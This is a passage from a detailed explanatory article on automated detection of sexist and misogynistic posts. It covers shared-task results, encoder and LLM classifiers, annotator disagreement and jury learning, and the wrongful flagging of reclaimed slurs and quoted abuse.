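The results of SemEval-2019 Task 5 were poor. The best English entry had a macro F1 of 0.651 and the runner-up 0.571, and about half of the 69 entries did worse than the organisers' word-count model. Indurthi, Syed and colleagues report in *FERMI at SemEval-2019 Task 5* that the winning system was right 65% of the time. A program that labelled every tweet harmless would have been right 58% of the time. *CiTIUS-COLE at SemEval-2019 Task 5* reports an F1 of about 81% on the training data and 36% on the official test.

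Some fall in performance is normal, because classifiers do better on posts that resemble the ones they trained on. HatEval probably made the fall worse, because most of its training tweets about women came from the 2018 misogyny competitions, while the organisers gathered most of the other data afterwards. A team could therefore fit the older vocabulary closely and still be unprepared for the test. Kirk and colleagues report that 89.1% of the errors made by HatEval's top three systems were false positives.

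### Encoder models

An encoder model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, takes word order and context into account. It represents each word as a list of several hundred numbers and revises those numbers, layer by layer, based on the other words in the post. The word "kind" therefore gets different numbers in "too kind for politics" and in "a kind of bread". Developers first train the model on a huge amount of ordinary text by hiding words and having it predict them. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on labelled posts. The last step is again a weighted sum followed by the logistic function.

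Guest and colleagues tested both kinds of model on the same Reddit data, where 8% of entries were misogynistic. The word-count model had a precision of 0.88, meaning that 88% of the entries it flagged were misogynistic, but it found only 7 of the 103 misogynistic entries in the test set. BERT found 30% of them, with a precision of 0.67. When the researchers gave misogynistic examples more weight during training, BERT found half, but its precision dropped to 0.38.

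Word-count models also did badly in the 2023 competition that Kirk and colleagues ran. The logistic regression model in *JudithJeyafreeda at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Andrew, 2023), which is the type described above, had an accuracy of 0.82 on the development data but an F1 of 0.52 on the test data. The accuracy was misleadingly high because 76% of the posts were not sexist.

### What kind of sexism?

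The 2023 competition asked for more than a yes or no. Kirk and colleagues argue that a bare label such as "sexist" confuses users whose posts a platform removes and makes mistakes harder to challenge. Their scheme has three levels. A classifier first decides whether a post is sexist, meaning abusive toward women because of their gender, which leaves "Men are trash" out by definition. It then assigns each sexist post to one of four categories, and finally to one of eleven subcategories within them:

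- Threats, plans to harm and incitement, with separate subcategories for threatening harm and for encouraging others to do it.
- Derogation, which covers explicit insults, expressions of hatred, and language that dehumanises women or reduces them to sexual objects.
- Animosity, which covers implicit sexism: casual use of gendered slurs, stereotypes, backhanded compliments and condescending advice.
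- Prejudiced discussion, which covers defending the mistreatment of individual women or discrimination against women in general.

The politics post belongs under animosity, most likely as a backhanded compliment, though it could also count as a stereotype. The marcher's post is more troubling. The scheme counts casual use of a gendered slur as sexism even when the writer means no attack, so a strict reading would label her post sexist.

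With several categories, the classifier computes a total for each and converts them with the softmax function, a version of the logistic function whose scores add up to 1. The score for category *i* is:

score_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_k))

If the politics post had totals of 2.0 for animosity, 1.5 for derogation, 0 for prejudiced discussion and −1 for threats, its scores would be about 0.56, 0.34, 0.08 and 0.03, so the classifier would choose animosity, but without much confidence.

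Scores fell steeply as the categories got finer. The best macro F1 was 0.87 for the yes-or-no question, 0.73 for the four categories and 0.56 for the eleven subcategories. The median entry scored 0.83, 0.62 and 0.42. Scores fell because more options leave more room for error, some subcategories differ only slightly, and the rarer ones have few examples. The 14,000 training posts included 64 backhanded compliments and 47 pieces of condescending advice. Macro F1 also gave the 14 test posts with condescending advice as much weight as the 205 that described women in derogatory terms.

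One remedy is to create more training examples. *Explaining Matters* (2025) did this for the five rarest subcategories and raised the score on the finest level to 0.60.

### Giving the rule to a language model

An LLM can label posts without any labelled examples. In *When in Doubt, Consult*, Alajmi and Pergola (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and three open models the one-line instruction "Classify the following text as sexist or not sexist." They tested the models on the 2023 competition data and on the tweets from the 2025 edition of EXIST, a yearly competition on detecting sexism in English and Spanish.

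The LLMs did worse than trained classifiers on both. On EXIST, GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.70 for sexist tweets, compared with 0.78 for an entry based on BERT and 0.82 for the best competition entry, which was built on an LLM with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Stronger LLMs have come out since, so the gap may have narrowed.

The comparison also puts the LLMs at a disadvantage, because a single line gives them very little information about how the annotators understood sexism. In EXIST, a tweet counts as sexist if it is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour. By that standard, the woman who copies out the abuse she receives has written a sexist tweet. An LLM that calls her post harmless is marked wrong for an answer most people would accept, and a platform that removed everything in EXIST's "sexist" class would remove her post.

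An LLM can agree more closely with human labels when its instructions include a definition of sexism. Alajmi and Pergola gave Llama 3.3 increasingly detailed instructions in six roles, such as a psychologist or a layperson, and measured its agreement with the human labels. Averaged over the roles, a short instruction with a few examples scored 0.44, and a fuller description of the role raised this only to 0.45. Adding EXIST's formal definition of sexism raised it to 0.57, and further examples and guidance raised it to 0.59.

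Developers now sell or give away models that label posts according to a written policy. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of such models that anyone can download and run. A moderator supplies the policy and a post, and the model returns a label and its reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power.

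The main attraction of a policy-reading model is that its rules are easy to change. When Meta deleted its ban on calling women property, a company in its position could have updated such a model by editing a sentence of the policy, whereas an encoder model would have needed relabeled examples and retraining. Perspective scores posts for fixed attributes such as toxicity, regardless of a platform's own rules. Jigsaw has announced that it will end the service after 2026, so sites and researchers that rely on it need a replacement.

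### Sending doubtful posts to a panel

Alajmi and Pergola's main proposal combines the two methods. They fine-tuned a small LLM, with 3 billion parameters, to work as an ordinary classifier that produces a score. If its confidence is high enough, its answer stands. Otherwise the post goes to a simulated panel, in which a much larger LLM plays a layperson, a linguist, a psychologist, a legal expert, a gender studies expert and a victim of sexism. The panel works in four steps:

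1. Each role labels the post, with a reason and a confidence score.
2. The roles respond to one another's arguments and may change their answers.
3. The LLM summarises the debate.
4. A second large LLM acts as judge and gives the final label.

In one case, the small model wrongly flagged a post as sexist. The panel concluded that the post mocked someone's looks rather than their gender, and the judge overruled the flag.

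The whole system set the best scores yet on EXIST 2025 (an F1 of 0.82, just ahead of the previous best) and on the first two levels of the 2023 data. Most of the improvement on the yes-or-no question came from better training, with several datasets and more weight on rare examples, which raised the small model's macro F1 from 0.78 to 0.90. The panel added about two more points.

The panel made a bigger difference for rare categories. The F1 for backhanded compliments rose from 0.23 to 0.97, though the test set contained only 18 of them. For posts that support the mistreatment of individual women, the F1 fell from 0.41 to 0.19. Alajmi and Pergola suggest that this category depends on a fine distinction that the labelled examples convey and six differing viewpoints blur.

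The panel receives only the posts that the small model classifies with low confidence, a weakness that the average scores don't show. Suppose the small model gave the politics post the score of 0.14 from the earlier example, which amounts to 86% confidence that the post is harmless. If the confidence cut-off were 80%, the post would never reach the panel, although the panel handles such posts best.

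### Accuracy, cost and consistency

The table gives macro F1 on the 2023 test data. The first four rows come from Kirk and colleagues, and the last three from Alajmi and Pergola.

| Method | Sexist or not | 4 categories | 11 subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commonest label | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Word-count model | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Single encoder model | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
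| Best competition entry for each level | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 with a one-line instruction | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Small LLM after fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Small LLM plus panel | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Training on labelled posts affects accuracy more than the choice between an encoder and an LLM. The small fine-tuned LLM beat GPT-5.2 at every level, and in 2023 a Google LLM won the four-category contest after the team tuned its prompt on the competition's data. Nearly all the encoder entries in the top three combined several models or were also trained on unlabelled posts from Reddit and Gab.

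Small models need much less computation than the panel. A doubtful post needs nine LLM calls, one for each of the six roles and one each for the debate, the summary and the judgement. Each call goes to a model with about 70 billion parameters. Based on model size alone, that takes roughly 200 times as much computation as one pass through the 3-billion-parameter classifier. If 5% of posts went to the panel, it would still use about ten times as much computation as the classifier used on all of them. Alajmi and Pergola accept that this may rule out the panel where decisions must be quick or budgets are small.

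LLMs are also less consistent than fine-tuned encoders, which normally give the same post the same score every time. An LLM that samples its answers can answer the same question differently each time, which is why the Google LLM's team took a majority vote over six runs. LLMs also disagree with one another. On the yes-or-no question, four models with the same instruction scored between 0.61 and 0.73. Alajmi and Pergola also cite a 2025 comparison by Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes in which hate speech decisions varied significantly between LLM-based systems. A user's post could therefore stay up or come down depending on which supplier the platform chose.

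### What the speaker meant

Every method so far works from the words of the post. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) argue in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*) that this is the wrong evidence. Under most platform policies and legal definitions, they write, whether a post is abusive depends on someone's state of mind, usually the speaker's, which software cannot reliably determine from the words. In their example, a speaker jokingly threatens to kill someone who keeps leaving them the dishes, and the classifier ToxicBERT takes the threat literally.

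A modern LLM would probably classify the joke about dishes correctly, because the sentence itself shows that it is a joke. It would do no better than ToxicBERT when two people could write the same words and mean different things. The marcher's sentence would be abuse if a man posted it about a group of women he despises. The EU directive's incitement offence requires intent, and American law on threats requires at least recklessness, so in both cases the court needs evidence about the person as well as the text.

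Platforms could drop intent from their rules and judge what a post expresses or the harm it does. Kirk and colleagues deliberately left the speaker's motive out of their categories because it is so hard to gauge. Wang and colleagues accept that some approaches put harm first, and direct their argument at rules that rely on intent.

Context still matters when intent is left out. Kirk and colleagues reread 100 test posts that the ten best systems had all misclassified, and decided that the human label was wrong for 24 of them. For nine of those, the right label depended on context. Many criticized one woman, and a reader could not tell whether the writer objected to what she had done or was using her to attack women in general.

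Wang and colleagues propose showing the conversation around a post to the people who label training data. Classifiers would receive it too, along with details such as the user's earlier posts. Collecting more data about users raises privacy concerns, though, and labelers who see more context may disagree more because each interprets it differently.

They also suggest that a platform could ask users to state their purpose before they share certain kinds of post. The woman copying out the abuse she received could then say that she is reporting it. Her abuser could give the same answer, so the platform would have to treat the reply as one piece of evidence among others.

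## Who decides what counts as sexist in the training data?

A classifier learns the judgements of the people who labelled its training posts. Those people often disagree about what is sexist, so someone has to decide how to turn their conflicting labels into training data. Kirk and colleagues accept that any classifier built on their data will inherit their annotators' values and their own, since they wrote the annotation guidelines.

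Outsiders often can't tell whose values the labels reflect. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, gave no information about the annotators' demographics. Researchers settled disagreements between annotators by simple majority vote in 48 datasets and discarded the disputed posts in nine.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two people each label the same 100 posts. Each calls 10 posts sexist, but only 4 posts are on both lists. They agree on those 4 and on the 84 that neither calls sexist, which is 88% agreement. Two people who each picked 10 posts at random would agree almost as often, 82% on average, because both would say "sexist" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and "not sexist" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

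Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the two people used:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

Krippendorff's alpha rests on the same idea but starts from disagreement. It also works with more than two annotators, and when some of them skipped some posts:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

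Here the observed disagreement is 0.12. The chance that two labels drawn at random from all 200 would differ is about 0.18, so alpha is 0.34. Alpha uses the same scale as kappa.

Guest and colleagues reported an overall kappa of 0.484, but agreement varied widely between categories. It was highest for misogynistic slurs and similar terms (0.56) and lowest for gendered personal attacks (0.15). They also point out that 85% of the disagreements in Waseem and Hovy's earlier collection of racist and sexist tweets concerned the sexism labels.

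Annotators find it harder to agree on finer categories. *Explaining Matters* reports that in every subcategory of sexism in Kirk's test set, the annotators were unanimous on at most a third of the posts.

### Crowdworkers and trained annotators

Kirk and colleagues compared crowdworkers with trained annotators on 200 posts, 57 of which the researchers had judged sexist. They first collected seven labels per post from 176 crowdworkers. The majority vote was right for 96% of the sexist posts but only 4% of the others, because the crowd labelled almost everything sexist. Overall, it was right about 30% of the time, hardly better than a program that always answers "sexist". The researchers then recruited and trained 19 women, whose majority vote was right for 96% of the posts.

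The comparison is somewhat biased toward the trained group. A label counted as "right" if it matched the researchers' answer, and the researchers apparently used the same 200 posts to screen applicants, so people who would have done badly never joined.

Other crowds have also erred toward labeling more posts as sexist. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, had 43 crowdworkers relabel 1,600 posts from Kirk's and Guest's datasets, with up to 23 labels per post. By majority vote, the crowdworkers labeled 503 posts sexist or misogynistic, up from 346 under the original labels. Among the 400 posts from Guest's data, the number more than doubled, from 47 to 97. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites a similar finding by Waseem, that amateurs label more text as hate speech than experts do, even after training.

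However, crowdworkers do not always label too much. When Davidson's crowdworkers had to choose between "hate speech" and "offensive", they chose the milder label for most sexist tweets. The labels therefore depend on the question researchers ask as well as on whom they ask.

Agreement among Jiang's crowdworkers was very low, with an alpha of only 0.02. Much of the disagreement probably reflects carelessness rather than differing views of sexism. People with settled, differing views would normally still agree on the obvious cases, and Jiang and colleagues warn that crowdworkers may give unreliable data.

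### Who disagrees, and why

The best-known study of annotators' beliefs concerns racism. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). People who thought offensive speech should be unrestricted also gave lower ratings, while those who thought hate speech was harmful gave higher ones. Women's ratings were modestly higher than men's, by about a third of a standard deviation.

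A second study was closer to how researchers usually build datasets, with 173 people rating 571 posts and six ratings per post. The link with racist beliefs appeared again but looked weaker, and the differences by gender and politics were no longer statistically significant.

Jiang and colleagues found that crowdworkers who scored high on hostile neosexism, which includes denying that women still face discrimination, were less likely to call a post sexist. So were those who favoured hierarchy between social groups. People who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism were more likely to call a post sexist, possibly because they hold traditional ideas about protecting women. That last result is uncertain, since the group with the highest scores showed no significant effect.

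Annotators' gender made little difference to how often they labelled tweets sexist in the EXIST dataset, where one woman and one man from each of three age groups label each tweet. Magnossão de Paula, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas*, counted the labels on 7,958 of these tweets. Women answered "sexist" 45.9% of the time and men 45.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. The youngest annotators, aged 18 to 22, did so slightly less often than the older groups, at 43.6%.

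Equal totals can hide disagreement about particular tweets. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) found that the majority vote among women matched the majority vote among men on 74% of EXIST tweets. Gender doesn't account for all of the disagreement on the other 26%, because any two panels of three people will disagree on some tweets.

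In Mohammadi and colleagues' statistical model, the tweet itself had by far the largest effect on the label. Differences between individual annotators came next, accounting for about a sixth as much variance as the tweets. Gender and age had no significant effect, but annotators who were Latino, had only a high school education or lived in Africa were less likely to answer "sexist". Mohammadi and colleagues attribute 8% of the variation to demographics, but that figure includes unexplained error, so the true share is probably smaller.

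The effect of annotators' politics can also change direction depending on the posts. In Sap's study, conservative annotators rated anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about American elections, annotators further to the right were slightly more likely to label them "hate speech".

These differences are large enough to change a minority of a classifier's decisions. The most direct evidence comes from *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), in which 18 moderators of online communities chose whose judgements a toxicity classifier should follow, and 14% of its decisions changed. The data covered toxic comments in general, so the share for sexism could be higher or lower. A platform that only balanced its annotators by gender would probably see a smaller effect, because men's and women's labels are similar overall.

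### Five labels on one post

Suppose five people label the fourth example post, "Women are too kind for politics". Two of them have been targets of online sexism and call it sexist. The other three read it as a clumsy compliment and call it harmless.

If two of five annotators label a post sexist and three do not, majority voting gives it the training label 0, "not sexist", exactly as if all five had agreed. If the same split recurs on a hundred similar posts, all hundred enter the training data as "not sexist", and the classifier learns to give benevolent sexism that label, unaffected by the two-fifths of annotators who objected each time.

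The simplest alternative is to train on the share of annotators who chose each label. The target for this post would then be 0.4, since 40% of annotators called it sexist. The classifier in the previous section gave the post a score of 0.14. Training on the share would raise that score toward 0.4, whereas training on the majority label would lower it toward 0.

EXIST encourages this method, known as learning with disagreement. Teams often measure the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the annotators' spread *p* with the classifier's spread *q*:

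KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

For the politics post, this is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.14) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.86), or about 0.20. It falls to zero when the classifier's score is 0.4. Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, trained a small network this way to judge memes. On the leaderboards that score how well a system predicts the spread, they came first in the hardest of three tasks and fourth in the other two. *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (2026) describes a compromise that trains on both the spread and the majority label.

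A score of 0.4 would not trigger removal at a threshold of 0.8, but it shows that people disagree about the post, which might be a reason to send it to a moderator. In *Detecting Sexism and Its Severity in German Online Comments*, Woodrow and Mieskes (2025) trained their models to predict, among other things, whether annotators would disagree about a comment.

### Modelling each annotator

The spread shows how many people objected, but not who they were. To keep that information, researchers can train a model to predict each annotator's label separately. Jiang and colleagues did this with several LLMs and gave them short descriptions of each annotator's demographics and attitudes. The descriptions raised one model's macro F1 from 0.64 to 0.66 but lowered another's from 0.50 to 0.43.

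Jury learning builds on the same idea. Gordon and colleagues borrowed techniques from recommender systems, which predict how a viewer would rate a film from the viewer's past ratings. Their system works in four steps:

1. The operator decides who should sit on the jury, for example six women and six men, with seats divided among racial groups.
2. The program draws annotators from the dataset who fit those seats.
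3. It predicts how each of them would rate the new post and averages the predictions.
4. It repeats the draw many times and takes the median of the averages.

Suppose the operator of such a system gives eight of twelve jury seats to people who have been targets of online sexism, and the model predicts that jurors will vote as the five annotators did. The jury then finds the politics post sexist by eight votes to four. If the seats were instead allotted in proportion to the five annotators, the jury would find the post harmless, even though the annotators' judgments are the same in both cases.

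The juries that Gordon's moderators chose had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset would have supplied by default. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. It can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, so the operator can see when a decision depends heavily on who is on the jury. However, the jurors are simulated, and the people they represent have not seen the post.

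### Whose judgements do LLMs copy?

LLMs can label posts far more cheaply than people can, so it matters whether their labels match some groups' judgments better than others'. Magnossão de Paula and colleagues compared five LLMs with the EXIST annotators, and all five agreed more with the women than with the men. Alpha was 0.415 with women and 0.371 with men for GPT-3.5, and 0.228 and 0.191 for GPT-4o. In *Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism*, Tavarez-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Vega and López-Monroy (2025) found that two 8-billion-parameter models from Meta and Google also agreed slightly more with women.

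The gap is consistent but narrow, and a bias toward women's opinions is only one possible explanation. If the women in the dataset agreed with one another more than the men did, any competent labeller would match them better. These models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Researchers have tried to correct such tilts by telling the model to answer as a particular kind of person, but this mostly fails. When Magnossão de Paula and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer as a man, its agreement with the male annotators (alpha) rose from 0.325 to 0.336. Telling it to answer as a woman raised that agreement further, to 0.360. Tavarez-Rodríguez and colleagues found that Meta's model matched the annotators best with no persona. In Mohammadi's tests, personas barely changed GPT-4o mini's results and cut the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Spanish tweets from 0.64 to 0.58.

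In Alajmi and Pergola's simulated panel, an LLM plays several roles, including a victim of sexism. The panel may well improve accuracy by making the model consider a post from several angles, but these results give little reason to think that the simulated victim answers as real victims would.

### Choosing the jury is a political choice

The main objection to jury learning is that whoever picks the jurors decides the verdict. Gordon and colleagues describe their method as progress in the hands of "a well-intentioned actor", and a platform's owner may not be one. Jiang's results suggest that an owner could make a sexism filter more lenient by choosing jurors with high neosexism scores, without changing the published rules. The jury also makes rules harder to follow, because users can read a policy before posting but can't look up how a simulated jury would vote.

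Allocating jury seats by group raises another problem, because members of a group disagree with one another. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* criticises studies that compare targeted groups with everyone else for treating each group as if its members all thought alike. A later section covers their disagreements over reclaimed slurs. Jury learning partly avoids this problem by modelling individuals and drawing a new set each time, but the operator still has to decide how many seats each group gets.

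Gordon and colleagues answer that choosing a jury is unavoidable. Majority voting also uses a jury, made up of whoever signed up for the labelling work, and nobody has to defend its composition. When the jury is chosen explicitly, critics can at least see the choice and dispute it.

Others would avoid juries by writing a detailed policy and training people to apply it, as Kirk and Guest did. Annotators then decide whether a post breaks the rules, so their own feelings about it matter less. Guest's annotators also discussed each disagreement in weekly meetings until they reached a consensus. They had marked 149 entries as counter-speech against misogyny, and only ten kept that label after the meetings. In *SWSR* (2021), a Chinese dataset of sexist comments, three PhD students agreed with a kappa of 0.82. Training seems to matter as much as the text of the policy, since Jiang's crowdworkers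 had the relevant parts of Kirk's and Guest's guidelines and still barely agreed.

A written policy reduces disagreement among annotators by letting whoever wrote it decide what counts as sexist. Annotators trained on Kirk's guidelines would probably label the politics post sexist, as a backhanded compliment, even though three of the five people in the example found it harmless. Annotators trained on Meta's current rules would probably allow it. Each team could reach a high kappa, yet classifiers trained on their labels would treat the post in opposite ways.

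## Why do classifiers remove reclaimed slurs, quoted abuse and feminist speech?

Reclaimed slurs, quoted abuse and feminist speech often contain the same words as misogynistic posts. A woman who describes a sexist attack repeats the attacker's vocabulary, and a classifier that has learned to link those words with misogyny scores her post as likely misogyny. Better training data and clearer instructions prevent many of these false positives, but they don't help when the platform's rules prohibit the post or when moderators confirm the classifier's mistake.

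### Neutral words for women

A classifier can learn to treat even a neutral word as a sign of abuse. Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, give the example of a classifier that labelled "You are a good woman" sexist because its training data contained many sexist tweets with words for women and few harmless ones.

An ordinary test doesn't reveal this problem, because the test tweets come from the same lopsided collection as the training tweets. Park and colleagues therefore filled templates such as "You are a (adjective) (identity term)" with words for men and women. This gave them 576 pairs of sentences, some abusive and some harmless, that differed only in gender. A fair classifier would treat both sentences in a pair alike.

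"Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection" (Park, Shin and Fung, 2018) tested several neural networks trained on about 18,000 tweets, mostly from Waseem and Hovy's collection. The networks wrongly flagged harmless sentences about women more often than the same sentences about men, by 14 to 37 percentage points. The gap stayed below 5 points when the same networks were trained on a different set of 60,000 tweets, which its creators had collected more systematically.

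The simplest remedy is to add a copy of every training tweet with the gendered words swapped, such as "he" for "she", which stops gender from predicting the label. In one network this cut the gap from 25 points to 4. When the researchers also started from word representations with gender stereotypes removed, the gap fell below 3 points, and accuracy on real tweets dropped only slightly.

That network now made mistakes about men and women equally often, but it was still inaccurate. Park and colleagues measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random abusive sentence above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. On the template sentences, the network's AUC rose only from 0.63 to 0.67. A different network that had also trained on the larger dataset first reached 0.91.

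*Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection* (Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini, 2019) reports a similar test of a misogyny classifier. The researchers trained it on the 4,000 English tweets from the 2018 EVALITA competition and tested it on 1,464 template sentences built around 12 words for women. Some sentences were hostile ("hit" followed by the word) and others were friendly ("appreciate" followed by the word). The rate of false positives varied widely depending on which word the sentence used.

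Nozza and colleagues addressed this by balancing the data for each word. Suppose 100 training tweets contain "women" and 70 of them are misogynistic, compared with 45% of the whole dataset. Adding 56 harmless tweets that contain "women" lowers the misogynistic share for that word to 45% (70 of 156), so the word alone is no longer evidence of misogyny. They took the extra tweets from Waseem and Hovy's collection, which had made Park's networks biased, but used only harmless ones.

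Balancing the training data cut an index of how much the false positive rate varied between words from 17.5 to 8.8. Adding the same number of random tweets cut it to 12.2, so extra data alone could account for more than half of the improvement, and balance for the rest. But the balanced classifiers also missed more misogynistic sentences, probably because every added tweet was harmless.

Balancing works only for words that someone has listed. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) describes a method that needs no list. During training, it discourages the model from concentrating on a few words.

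Template sentences are artificial; few people would post only "You are a woman". The people most at risk of being wrongly flagged are those who write about their own experience. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) warns that a classifier that relies on identity words may flag posts in which people disclose or report the hate they have faced. Such posts naturally name the group under attack.

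### Reclaimed slurs

Slurs are harder to classify than neutral words because many uses are abusive, so it is reasonable for a classifier to give them weight. The error comes from giving too little weight to context, such as the word "proud" in the marcher's post about herself and her friends.

In the best-known example, the toxicity algorithm used for comments on the *New York Times* website ranked tweets by contestants on *RuPaul's Drag Race* as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021), which reports this result, draws on research into "mock impoliteness", the habit among LGBTQ people of trading insults to cope with hostility. Software that measures how toxic a text is may fail to account for this function and penalise the people it should protect.

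Perspective estimates how likely people are to find a comment rude or disrespectful, so a white nationalist who writes politely can score low. The comparison between drag queens and white nationalists shows that toxicity is a poor measure of hatefulness. It does not show how many drag queens lost posts, because it measured scores, not removals.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested whether language models could detect harmful speech better if told who was speaking. They started with three million tweets by about 3,000 people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. From these they picked tweets that used a slur without contempt but got a high toxicity score from Detoxify, an open-source classifier. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, then filled the blanks with eight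 different words.

Six transgender and non-binary annotators then judged whether the posts were harmful, once assuming that the author belonged to the group the slur targets and once assuming that the author did not.

Dorn and colleagues found that five language models did worst on posts whose wording suggested that the author belonged to the targeted group, with an F1 of at most 0.24. Telling the models who the author was and asking them to reason step by step brought only limited improvement. The researchers conclude that the models rely on slurs as keywords and overlook signs of who is speaking.

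The test was severe because every template came from a tweet that Detoxify had already scored as toxic. The low F1 may also exaggerate the problem, since a modest number of false alarms would be enough to lower it if the annotators found few of these posts harmful. The result is good evidence that the models made this mistake, but weak evidence of how often they would make it on a random sample of posts.

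Dorn's earlier work covered ordinary tweets as well as those with slurs. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024), an article from her university, quotes her as saying that the less represented a gender group was, the higher its tweets' toxicity scores. A higher score isn't always an error, but the researchers attribute the pattern to algorithms that misread language common in queer communities.

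### The MultiPRIDE competition

MultiPRIDE, held in 2026, was the first shared task on reclaimed slurs to cover several languages. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta et al., 2026) describes the task's dataset of 4,983 social media posts in Italian, Spanish and English. The researchers searched for terms related to homosexuality, then used words such as "pride" and "rainbow" to select posts more likely to contain reclaimed language.

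Five native speakers judged whether the terms in each post were "used in a reclaimed way", and the majority decided the label. The organisers recruited 165 annotators and tried to balance the groups by gender and by whether members identified as LGBTQ+. Nineteen teams then built systems to predict the labels.

The table gives the systems' macro F1 scores. The scores for a program that labels every post "not reclaimed" can be calculated from the share of reclaimed posts in each language.

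| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Share labelled reclaimed | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Annotator agreement (alpha) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Always answering "not reclaimed" | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Organisers' encoder model | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Best system, text only | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Best system, text and author's biography | 0.90 | 0.74 | Not tested |

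Much of the high Italian score came from vocabulary. Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza (2026), in *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE*, took second place in Italian with a word-count model like the one described earlier, which ignores who is speaking. In Ferrando's count of terms in the test posts, "trans" appeared in 456 Italian posts, only five of which were labelled as reclaimed. A common slur for gay men, spelled with two letters swapped, appeared in 32 posts, all labelled as reclaimed. A system could therefore get most posts right by learning which word went with which label.

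Even this model missed about a fifth of the posts with reclaimed slurs. If a platform used it to exempt such posts from removal, the ones it missed would not be exempted.

English was much harder. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.62, which ranked fifth. On the reclaimed posts alone, the F1 was 0.31. The system found 32% of them, and only 30% of the posts it labelled reclaimed were. The macro F1 was higher mostly because it includes the score on posts that were not reclaimed, which were the majority and easier to classify.

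The English labels are doubtful, because an alpha of 0.16 means that annotators agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. One post labelled as reclaimed is a joke whose author claims to use a slur for trans people only when talking about car transmissions. The car term is a different word with the same spelling, so the post does not reclaim the slur. A system that correctly disagrees with such a label is marked wrong.

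Large language models had no clear advantage. The winning English entry combined Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku with a database of reclaimed terms, but the other winners did not rely on an LLM. Crescenzi and colleagues tried a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters and no training on the task. It labelled 216 of 218 Italian posts as reclaimed, an error that would leave abuse online if a platform used the model for moderation.

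### Does it help to know who is speaking?

Giving classifiers users' biographies mostly did not help, although the organisers expected it to, since the same slur can be abuse from one person and solidarity from another. Of the systems that teams entered both with and without biographies, more than half did worse with them, and the largest gain was about 0.03. Several teams blamed the biographies themselves, which often contain phrases like "Music lover" or the name of a city.

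Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, used an LLM to judge whether each tweet and its author's biography suggested that the author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community or stood in solidarity with it. They trained one encoder on those judgements and combined it with a second encoder that detected reclaimed slurs. In their own tests, the combined model did no better than a single encoder, with a macro F1 of 0.88 against 0.90 in Italian and 0.64 against 0.67 in Spanish.

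They also acknowledge the privacy problem. A platform that used this method would be guessing its users' sexuality to decide whether they may use a word. People who keep their identity private would gain least from it, and in a country that punishes homosexuality, a stored guess could be dangerous.

MultiPRIDE has little data on reclaimed misogynistic slurs because its search terms concerned homosexuality. In the English test posts, "bitch" appeared 52 times and "slut" five times, and neither was ever labelled as reclaimed. "Whore" appeared in seven posts, one of which was labelled as reclaimed. A classifier that treated all three words as never reclaimed would therefore make only one mistake on them in this test, but it would misclassify every post that does reclaim them. Ferrando and colleagues plan to add slurs aimed at other communities.

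### Quoting abuse in order to condemn it

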